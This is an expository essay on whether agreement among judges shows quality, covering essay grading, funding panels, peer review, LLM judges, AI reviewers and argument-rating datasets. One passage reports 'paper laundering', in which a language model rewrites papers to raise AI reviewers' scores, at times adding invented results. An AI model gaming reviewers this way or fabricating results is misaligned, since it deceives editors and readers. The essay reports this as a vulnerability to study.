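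Critics object that real evaluations lack the time and equality that deliberation requires. They say that confident speakers will still dominate and that evaluators have no democratic mandate to reform local democracy. House and Howe accept that no study can fully meet the ideal, but they see it as a guide to reducing bias. They argue that if an evaluator ignores differences in power, the more powerful groups get their way by default, so the study isn't neutral. This is a strong reply for a decision that affects a whole district, but deliberation on this scale is no use to an examiner with thousands of essays to grade.

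### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton of the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States studied how readers grade writing when nobody tells them what to value. Their 53 readers came from six fields: English teaching, social science, natural science, writing and editing, law, and business. The readers used nine grades to mark 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability.

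Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and all received at least five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, so in a typical pair, one reader's grades accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the other's. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a reader's profession was a poor predictor of the standard that reader applied.

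The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical technique that can find groups of readers whose grades tend to rise and fall together. It revealed five "schools of thought". To interpret them, the researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings. Broad (2003), in *To Tell the Truth*, lists the five factors that resulted:

| Factor | Qualities it covers |
|---|---|
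| Ideas | Relevance, clarity, quantity, development, persuasiveness |
| Form | Organisation and analysis |
| Flavour | Style, interest, sincerity |
| Mechanics | Errors of punctuation, grammar and so on |
| Wording | Choice and arrangement of words |

These groups explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variability in the grades was either random or due to individual readers' peculiar preferences, and the analysis could not separate the two. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were better. In an earlier ETS study with 20 readers and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found considerable agreement and only three weak groups, which they warned might be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the groups in the larger study, but the labels still depend on how the researchers interpreted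 the comments.

Diederich and colleagues set out to reveal differences of opinion, not to remove them, yet they called the spread of grades "disturbing". Broad thinks they discarded their best finding. The researchers acknowledged that competent readers "will genuinely differ in tastes and standards", but they treated the differences as an obstacle to agreement, and testers went on to build scoring guides from the five factors.

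Haswell (2014) is kinder in *Paul B. Diederich?* to Diederich, who disliked school grades and wanted detailed records of each student's growth. In 1966 Diederich turned the factors into a scale with eight weighted criteria. According to Haswell, Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, but others used it to give papers a single mark. A list of criteria can evidently serve either purpose, depending on whether anyone looks at the separate ratings.

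### How training produced agreement

Testers needed readers to agree more than this because American colleges could use multiple-choice tests instead, which machines could score consistently. ETS researchers revived the essay test in the 1960s with holistic scoring, in which a reader gives the whole essay one score. *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2024) describes the procedure. Students wrote on set topics under the same conditions. Before scoring, readers discussed sample essays that illustrated the scores and practised until they could apply the scoring guide consistently. Two readers then scored each essay independently, and a third often settled their differences.

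Programmes that used versions of this method for portfolios of student work reported reliability of around 0.8. The comparison with 0.31 is inexact because researchers calculated their figures in different ways. O'Neill cites a review by Cherry and Meyer that found at least eight ways of calculating reliability, and many studies with no stated method. Some programmes took their figures from practice sessions instead of live scoring. Others replaced one of the two disagreeing scores with the third reader's, which makes the original readers look more consistent than they were.

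Simple agreement percentages can mislead too, because readers sometimes agree by chance. If two readers each score essays at random, giving 80% of them a 3 and the rest a 2, they will agree on about 68% (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

Even allowing for these flaws, training probably increased agreement. Broad credits scoring guides with making it affordable to assess actual writing and with giving students public criteria they could hold their examiners to. But he thinks that a guide that succeeds in narrowing what readers value leaves students marked on different values from those their teachers taught, while one that fails misrepresents how readers reached the marks.

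Instructors at an institution that Broad calls City University judged portfolios without a scoring guide. Broad's *Textual Criteria* counts 89 kinds of criteria that they mentioned, of which 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned its context and 21 were other factors. Some of these may have been reasons that instructors gave after deciding, but a guide with five headings could hardly have covered them all.

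Some colleges got readers to agree without retraining their tastes. O'Neill reports that in Smith's system for placing students in writing courses, each reader decided whether a student belonged in the course that reader had most recently taught. These decisions were more reliable than those from conventional holistic scoring. Experienced teachers of the same course could agree on who would cope with it without agreeing on what makes prose good. This suggests that a designer can sometimes get agreement by asking a more specific question when a more detailed rubric wouldn't produce it.

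Trained scoring also helped make automated judges possible. O'Neill quotes Williamson's 2003 remark that programs could already replicate scores "for a particular reading of student writing". A program that learns from trained readers' marks reproduces the reading they were trained to give, not the variety that Diederich and colleagues found.

### Validity without agreement

Educational testers distinguish an assessment's reliability, or how consistent its results are, from its validity, or how well the evidence supports the conclusions and decisions people base on those results. They traditionally considered reliability necessary for validity. Pamela Moss, a specialist in educational measurement, questioned this in her 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?"

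Moss worried that the demand for consistent scores favours standardised tasks, which can't capture some kinds of intellectual work. Her example, reported in Lynne's *Theory Under Construction* (2004), is a teacher's portfolio. In a conventional assessment, readers score each entry independently, without knowing anything about the teacher or the other entries. Moss asked whether the decision might be fairer if experts who knew all the work interpreted it as a whole, debated their differences and tried to reach a consensus. Universities already make hiring and tenure decisions in much the same way.

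When readers score separately, any difference between their scores lowers the reliability figure. If they discuss the work instead, a dissenting reader may point out something the others missed and change their minds. Moss wanted assessors to have another defensible method when conventional reliability didn't suit the work, not a general replacement for it.

The statistician Robert Mislevy (1994) replied in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that whether an assessment can be valid without reliability depends on what the word means. If it means only correlations between raters and similar statistics, an assessment can be valid without it. But if it means that the evidence is credible enough to support the conclusion, every assessment needs it, because a conclusion based on misleading evidence can be correct only by coincidence.

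Mislevy's reply leaves room for Moss's panels, but they would have to show that their consensus came from good arguments. It could instead have come from the influence of the most senior panelist, and the candidate can't tell which. One way to check is to give the same portfolio to a second panel. If that panel reaches the opposite decision for different reasons, both sets of reasons are worth knowing, but the candidate's career still depended on which panel reviewed the portfolio.

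Converting a detailed judgement into a number creates its own problems. Lynne describes how Delandshere and Petrosky developed a certification procedure for American teachers in which judges wrote interpretive summaries of each teacher's work. Because the system also required scores, Delandshere and Petrosky made rubrics to convert the summaries, and found the process "contrived, somewhat arbitrary, and overly reductionist". Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998), officials at the body that ran senior secondary assessment in Queensland, argue in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* that standardisation and judgement in context both have a role, but that judgement should have a larger one than before.

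### Funding panels and disciplinary standards

Funding panels have to compare proposals from fields with different standards. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how they do this in *How Professors Think* (2009). Her research included 81 interviews with panellists from five fellowship competitions in the social sciences and humanities. They had to agree on a short list of winners, although some wanted tests of general hypotheses and others wanted close interpretation of particular cases.

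Panellists could use the same criterion and mean different things by it. In a 2004 article on what panellists meant by originality, Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard found that humanists and historians most valued a new approach, while social scientists most often mentioned a new method.

Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009) found that panellists thought fairness meant judging each proposal by the standards most appropriate to its own field, rather than translating every discipline's standards into general criteria for all proposals. The researchers called this cognitive contextualization. On this view, a literary scholar who reads an economist's proposal should ask whether it is good economics, not complain that it treats people as data. Lamont also found that panellists usually deferred to colleagues with expertise in a proposal's field, and expected the same courtesy in return.

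This practice allows a panel to use several standards and still produce one verdict on each proposal. But if the panel judges one proposal excellent history and another excellent economics, and can fund only one, neither discipline's standard can settle the choice. A proposal that combines two fields doesn't fall under a single discipline's standard. Deference can also protect a discipline's bad habits, since outsiders are often the most likely to question them.

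The interviews show what panellists consider fair, which isn't always what they do. Lamont describes panellists who favoured work that resembled their own, and others who traded support for each other's preferred candidates. The study also didn't test whether the winning projects turned out better than the losing ones would have. Its strongest evidence is for a narrower claim, that experts with different standards can work together without first agreeing on a common one.

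### Several criteria, one score

Many reviewers have to turn their opinions into an overall score before a panel meets. Converting different qualities into a common measure is called commensuration. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015), the philosopher Carole Lee argues that reviewers can introduce bias at this step even if they have judged each criterion fairly. The bias arises when they systematically prioritize some criteria over others in a way that conflicts with the aims of science.

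Lee discusses the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. For years its reviewers scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) on significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. They also gave an overall impact score, which NIH told them not to calculate by averaging the other scores. Analyses found that the approach score, which covers the research plan and methods, predicted the overall score best.

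A preference of this kind can decide which proposal wins, as it can with papers A and B. If most reviewers give extra weight to approach, proposals with safe methods will tend to beat daring ones, even though no one at the funder adopted that as a policy. Lee sees the opposite danger in journals, where reviewers may put novelty ahead of sound methods and so discourage replications and negative results.

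Later work by Erosheva, Lee and colleagues (2020) shows that the problem doesn't always arise when reviewers combine the criteria. They investigated why Black applicants to NIH received worse overall scores than white applicants, and found that the gap was already present in the scores for the separate criteria. They found little evidence for their suspicion that reviewers combined the criteria differently for the two groups. Publishing the weights would not have solved this problem, and a fairer formula would have carried the disparity into the overall scores.

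Lee looks for remedies in the way institutions organise review. A journal can ask reviewers only whether a paper is sound and leave its importance to readers, as *PLOS ONE* does. Computer scientists have proposed learning a single combining rule from many reviewers' scores. NIH changed its criteria in January 2025, and its reviewers now give one score for a project's importance and another for its rigour and feasibility. They judge applicants' expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, which works much like one of Scriven's bars. Each reviewer still decides how to weigh importance against rigour in the overall score.

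## What agreement among judges does and does not show

When reviewers who weigh importance and rigour differently give a proposal the same overall score, we should trust the score more only if the proposal's quality is the best explanation for their agreement. They may instead agree because they had the same training, followed the same rubric or admired the same polished writing.

### How shared errors cancel the benefit of more judges

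In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a question has a right answer, such as whether a proof contains an error, and each judge gets it right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three judges on a panel are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven judges, this rises to 92.2%.

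The result holds only if the judges are competent and do not share the same errors. If eleven judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 25% of the time. To see the effect of shared errors, suppose that on half of all papers, every judge goes by one common cue, such as how professional the paper looks, and that this cue is also right 70% of the time. The panel becomes less accurate, even though each judge is as accurate as before.

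| | Independent errors | Common cue on half the papers | Common cue on every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Majority of three is right | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
| Majority of eleven is right | 92.2% | 81.1% | 70% |
| Three judges are right when unanimous | 92.7% | 76.1% | 70% |

As the judges agree more, adding judges helps less. When they all follow the cue on every paper, eleven judges agree perfectly but are no better than one. A designer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which column applies. One way to find out is to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as writing style, and see whether all the judges' scores move together.

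The calculation also assumes there is a right answer. Two judges who care most about originality will both prefer paper B to paper A, and neither is making a mistake. A hundred more judges with the same priorities would also choose B, but their agreement would show only how widely those priorities are shared.

### Agreement about polish

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether judge models agree about substance or appearance. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Each judge scored the work at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies at random, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

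When the researchers averaged each model's scores, the judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. On individual pieces of writing, the average correlation was only 0.72. The averages are therefore reliable for finding which model writes best, but a training reward applies to individual pieces, where the judges agree much less.

The judges also agreed less about better writers. The average correlation was 0.81 for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and 0.76 for models trained to reason before they answer. Song and colleagues think that judges fall back on superficial features when the writing is good. But part of the difference may arise because base models produce anything from nonsense to passable prose, and correlations tend to be higher when the items differ more.

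One task was to write an investor pitch for an education start-up in China. A model proposed an after-school tutoring business and projected 300% annual growth. The judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident projections. None of them accounted for China's 2021 ban on for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren.

The researchers then had each judge prepare before scoring by recalling knowledge about the subject, listing its possible biases and writing a rubric for that task. Claude's score for the tutoring pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. Across all the tasks, preparation lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by Qwen3-235B.

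The effect differed by subject. Preparation raised the correlation by 0.22 for educational writing and by 0.27 for academic writing, but lowered it by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues explain that knowledgeable judges can share professional standards for educational and academic work, but have no shared standard for whether a Gothic horror story should put dread before psychological ambiguity. This is plausible, but a fall of 0.06 is small. The figures by subject are also hard to reconcile with the overall average fall of 0.18 at the same temperature.

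Without human ratings, the experiment can't show that the prepared judges were more accurate. Preparation may have made them examine the substance more closely, as it did for two of the three judges of the tutoring pitch, or it may have given them more chances to make mistakes. The pitch is better evidence than the experiment because anyone can check the law.

Song and colleagues also tested the effect of the rubrics. When each judge wrote its own, the average correlation was 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1's answers and 0.25 for Qwen3-235B's. They then gave all three judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let each judge fill in the details. The correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. They conclude that much of the agreement reported for judge models comes from the shared rubric. But judges with different rubrics apply different standards, so we should expect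 them to disagree. Their agreement under shared headings may be sound, though it doesn't show that they would have chosen those headings themselves.

### Agreement with people who disagree

Designers usually care more about whether a judge agrees with people than about whether it agrees with other judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this check on three collections of ratings from software engineering. Three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change), and nine students rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers sorted the items by how much the raters agreed and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

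On the summaries whose content all three people had rated differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median human rating was 0.45 for Java code and 0.41 for Python, while the raters' alpha with one another was close to zero. This does not show that GPT-4-turbo is a better judge than a human, because a median is easier to match than the individual ratings. If three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5, a judge that answers 3 matches the median exactly but is two points away from two of the raters.

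Selecting the contested summaries adds a second distortion. A summary counts as contested because the raters disagreed about it, so their agreement on these summaries is bound to be low. A judge that played no part in the selection isn't affected in this way. To measure the effect, the researchers put a human in the judge's place. They used two raters to pick out the contested summaries, then compared the third rater with those two. The third rater agreed with the other two more than they agreed with each other, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was only 0.26 and 0.30, so the selection effect alone could account for it.

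The commit messages show the effect of the median more clearly. For the messages whose explanation of the change was most disputed, GPT-4's alpha with the median of all six raters was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with one another was 0.40. When the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. When they compared GPT-4 with individual raters instead, it kept a small lead of 0.07.

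Over all the items, people agreed with one another more than the judges agreed with them in each of nine comparisons, although the difference for readability could be chance. Three newer models and two systems that combine several AI agents gave no consistent improvement, but the newer models had to use prompts written for their predecessors, which may have held them back. Even on summaries that all three people had rated identically, these five newer systems reached an alpha of only 0.52 to 0.68 for content. Reasonable disagreement among people can't explain that, so a designer should look for a judge's mistakes on these items. On contested items, where several ratings may be defensible, low agreement might not indicate a mistake.

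### AI reviewers and their scores

Researchers have tested these questions mainly on scientific peer review, partly because conferences publish so many reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI reviewers agree too much. They studied all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A detector had classified 21% of these reviews as written entirely by AI. In a separate experiment, they had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers.

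In the 60-paper experiment, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and an average correlation of 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Two human reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference, so an AI reviewer predicted a human's score about as well as another human did.

If the correlation of 0.49 between the two models' scores arose only because they detect the same quality as people do with less noise, the correlation between AI and human scores should be about √(0.14 × 0.49) = 0.26. The average is lower, at 0.15, which suggests that the models also share something that people don't. This may be an error, a standard or an effect of the prompt, which was the same for both. The estimate is rough because it is based on 60 papers, and the results differed by model: GPT-5.1 reached 0.26 and Claude 0.12.

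A second experiment gives better evidence of shared errors. The researchers had a language model rewrite the 60 papers to earn higher scores, using an AI review as a guide but running no new experiments. This "paper laundering", as they call it, costs about 25 cents a paper. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, it raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, and clearer writing can deserve a slightly higher score, but one paper had gained a section of invented results, which can't justify any increase. Reviewing models from two different companies were vulnerable to this rewriting, so a second AI reviewer would be a poor safeguard against it.

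Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted. Using 8,015 papers that had received both kinds of review, they measured how often the scores would identify the accepted paper in a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper. Average human scores did so 82.2% of the time and average AI scores 71.0%. This isn't a fair test of quality, because the scores helped decide which papers were accepted. If decision-makers gave less weight to reviews that read like a machine's, human scores would predict acceptance better even if they were no more accurate. Papers also tended to have more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier. Among papers with at least two of each, the gap was smaller, with human scores at 79.8% and AI scores at 75.1%.

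### Similar reviews and repeated criticisms

Two reviewers can give the same score for different reasons, so researchers also compare the text of the reviews. Baumann and colleagues converted each ICLR review into a list of numbers that represents its language and meaning, and measured how close the lists were. Across different papers, the AI-written reviews had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The difference was much larger in the experiment, where reviews of the same paper scored 0.882 if AI had written them and 0.811 if people had. Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases, such as "how does the method handle", which appeared in 21.7% of Claude's reviews.

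Reviewers can describe a paper in nearly the same words but weigh its qualities differently, or apply the same standards but describe different flaws. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of text similarity doesn't directly capture differences in viewpoint or argument. When they limited it to the sections on weaknesses and questions, the gap between AI and human reviews of the same paper widened, so boilerplate summaries aren't the only cause of the gap.

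*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviewers were the journals' own, and the AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms. The researchers then used a language model to decide which criticisms made the same point about the same part of a paper. Pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI reviewer.

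The sixfold difference arises partly because the human reviewers made more criticisms, about nine each, while the AI reviewers could make at most five and averaged about four. Suppose two reviewers share two criticisms. If they make nine each, 2 of the 81 possible pairs match, or 2.5%. If they make four each, 2 of 16 match, or 12.5%. But the scientists did notice the AI reviewers repeating each other, and 28 of their 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses were about the repetition.

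Repetition is harmless if the repeated point is right, and most of the AI reviewers' points were right. The scientists judged between 82% and 86% of them correct, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated best on each paper. They also found the correct AI criticisms more significant on average. For GPT-5.2, 60.0% of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human.

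The AI reviewers' mistakes had a pattern, however. The most common complaint about them, with 54 comments, was that they ignored what a field treats as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper because outsiders couldn't reproduce its analysis from the published details. The expert replied that this information stays inside CERN, the laboratory where the work was done, and that nobody expects the authors to release it. The criticism is like asking an ethnographer to preregister a study, and here too the outsider may have a point. But if three AI reviewers all made it, an editor might take their agreement as independent confirmation, when it could come from a single gap in the models' knowledge of physics.

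The scientists also disagreed among themselves, mostly about how significant a criticism was. Two of them assessed the same criticism in 908 cases, and they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct. Among the 743 criticisms that both could rate for significance, they agreed on 59.9%. Significance had three levels and correctness only two, but the difference remained large after the researchers corrected for chance agreement.

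In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for the same kind of repetition in reviews that conferences and journals had used. A language model listed the problems each review raised and matched them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The reviews did not get shorter, but a third reviewer added an average of 5.46 new problems to the first two reviewers' lists, down from 6.12.

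Gusev compared pairs of reviews of the same paper and found that the problems they raised overlapped more when a detector had flagged both reviews as written or edited by AI. In 2026 and 2027, the overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher for these pairs than for pairs with two unflagged reviews. Style explains little of this difference, since having a model polish or rewrite old human reviews raised the overlap by less than a point. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI in ways the detector missed. Reviewers who turn to AI may also have made the more obvious criticisms anyway. Gusev does not claim to have shown that AI caused the change.

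Designers can influence how much AI reviews overlap. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), models trained on existing reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02 on a measure of variety, while a system of several agents that searches the literature separately for each review scored 0.31. Human committees scored 0.43. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training a reviewing model on AI-written reviews makes its ratings cluster and its comments less varied. It also warns that more variety doesn't necessarily mean better reviews. Random mistakes could add variety and make the reviewers look independent without making them competent.

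### Human reviewers are noisy too

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review each of 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of the papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have differed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed even less about which papers were excellent. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists.

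*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a similar result from the same conference in 2014, when two committees reviewed 170 of the 1,678 submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

Even unanimous committees sometimes disagreed with each other. For 24 of the papers in 2021, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject. Anyone who saw only one of those committees would have thought the case was clear. Carelessness probably explains some of this, but the organisers also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors, who had presumably read their joint papers, disagreed about which was better about a third of the time.

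Baumann and colleagues accept that human review is noisy, but argue that people's errors partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews, while AI errors don't because the models share them. There is some evidence for this. Individual ICLR reviewers' scores correlated at 0.18, while the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.58 even before the reviewers discussed the papers. However, these figures come from different conferences. A typical paper also gets only three or four reviews, so most of the noise that averaging could remove is still there.

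AI reviewers don't share all of their errors either. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) gave one model several reviewing personas, such as a theorist who looks for formal rigour and an empiricist who looks for sound experiments. On 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, the best persona matched the conference's decision to accept or reject 71.9% of the time, and a majority vote of all the personas matched it 75.1% of the time. This modest gain is what one would expect from judges whose errors overlap a great deal but not completely. A further agent that checked the personas' claims and wrote a combined verdict matched 81.8% of decisions, so most of the improvement came from checking reasons rather than counting votes. The average human reviewer matched 83.9%, but the human reviewers had influenced the decisions.

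The AAAI-26 conference gave every paper an AI review alongside the human ones, and Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Respondents rated the reviews on nine qualities, on a scale from −2 to 2, and preferred the AI reviews on six. The largest leads were 0.67 for finding technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, finding them more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions.

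Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more enthusiastic about the AI reviews than committee members were, perhaps because those reviews never recommended rejection. Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% said that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. If they are right, people and AI miss different problems, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel should help more than adding a second AI reviewer to the first. The low overlap between human and AI criticisms of the *Nature* papers also suggests that they notice different problems.

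The largest randomised trial so far tested a narrower question, whether human reviewers should be allowed to use AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran in 2026. Some reviewers could use a language model to understand a paper or polish their text, but not to judge the paper, and others could not use one at all. The organisers randomly chose 1,686 papers, 10% of those whose authors accepted limited AI use, and moved them to reviewers who could not use AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed AI.

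The two groups' average scores could be equal even if reviewers had started to make the same mistakes. Their errors would then have cancelled out less, and average scores would have varied more from paper to paper. These averages varied slightly less where the rules allowed AI, with a standard deviation of 0.72, against 0.74 under the ban. But the two groups behaved more alike than their rules suggest. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted using one in a forbidden way.

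## Judging philosophical arguments and research proposals

An editor can check a reviewer's claim that a proof has a gap by looking for the gap, but has no similar way to check a claim that an objection to a moral theory is weak, or that one untried research project is more promising than another. Researchers have still built datasets for testing automated judges on philosophical arguments and research proposals, using experts' ratings in place of an answer key. The datasets differ in what their makers did when the experts disagreed.

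### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study what they call conceptual questions. These have no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by argument. Their main thesis is that arguments about such questions are easier to judge and less controversial than the answers.

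Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob objects that the theory can't handle infinite amounts of good. They may never agree about utilitarianism, but they can agree that Bob's objection is reasonable if Alice hasn't mentioned infinity, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues add that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but both sides often accept that certain arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

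The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects from decision theory to politics. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, scoring each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
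| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism |

Raters also recorded whether the critique kept to a single issue, and they gave the critique an overall score. Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6. Raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall score.

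One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises are supposed to state facts, and the moral conclusion follows from them. According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because premise 1 only reports a belief and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they really ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

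Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", so the raters must have distinguished the critiques by their reasoning. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 because it treated the report of a moral belief as a moral claim. That rating is a mistake, and a multi-standard judge would have no reason to present it as the verdict of another standard.

### Where the raters still disagreed

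To test agreement, four of the paper's authors rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two other researchers rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences in meetings, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between ratings with a weighted average of the differences in scores, where 0 means identical. Individuals' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 from the group's final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 from it. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.169 away.

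This comparison favours the human raters, because their own ratings are part of the average. GPT-5 still did worse when they didn't have that advantage. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

Most of the large disagreements came from different interpretations of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion brought the vast majority of them to within 0.3. The raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is the most direct support for the thesis. But the researchers don't report how much the raters agreed about conclusions in general, and they accept that other raters might have produced different results.

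Three large disagreements remained after discussion, including one over a critique of a position on freedom. The position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. All of them gave it 1 for centrality, so they agreed about what it attacked. Their strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

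An average of 0.63 would hide that three raters found the critique strong and one did not. The dataset keeps every original rating, and raters who change their minds add a new rating with a comment explaining why. However, the paper's main ranking of models uses only Cooper's ratings, which cover all but five of the critiques, so a model does well in that ranking by matching one careful rater.

The rubric also settles points that careful philosophers could dispute. For example, if a position has two equally plausible readings, raters have to score a critique mainly against the reading on which the critique does worse. A philosopher who thought authors should be held responsible for their own ambiguity would score many critiques higher without misunderstanding any of them.

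### Can several ratings of an argument be valid?

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) starts from the view that an argument may have several valid assessments and no single true one. Perspectivism applies this view to data by keeping individual ratings and training models to represent the differences between them. The paper reviews 103 datasets of argument quality and finds individual ratings in only 24. The makers of three datasets had excluded annotators whose ratings were inconsistent with their peers', which the paper criticises for assuming that differences between annotators are errors.

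The review also compares the ratings that experts, students and paid online workers gave the same 304 arguments. Agreement on overall quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.443 among the experts, 0.233 among the students and 0.140 among the online workers. For experts and students together it was 0.126. Even a model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average ratings would have predicted the students' ratings more or less at random.

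Low agreement is weak evidence that every rating is valid, since careless raters would disagree too. The review acknowledges that it doesn't separate errors from legitimate differences, but argues that the experts' modest agreement shows real subjectivity, because they had developed the criteria themselves. Developing the criteria may also explain why they agreed more than anyone else, and it could explain part of the agreement in Cooper and colleagues' test, where the four people who rated every critique had all co-written the paper.

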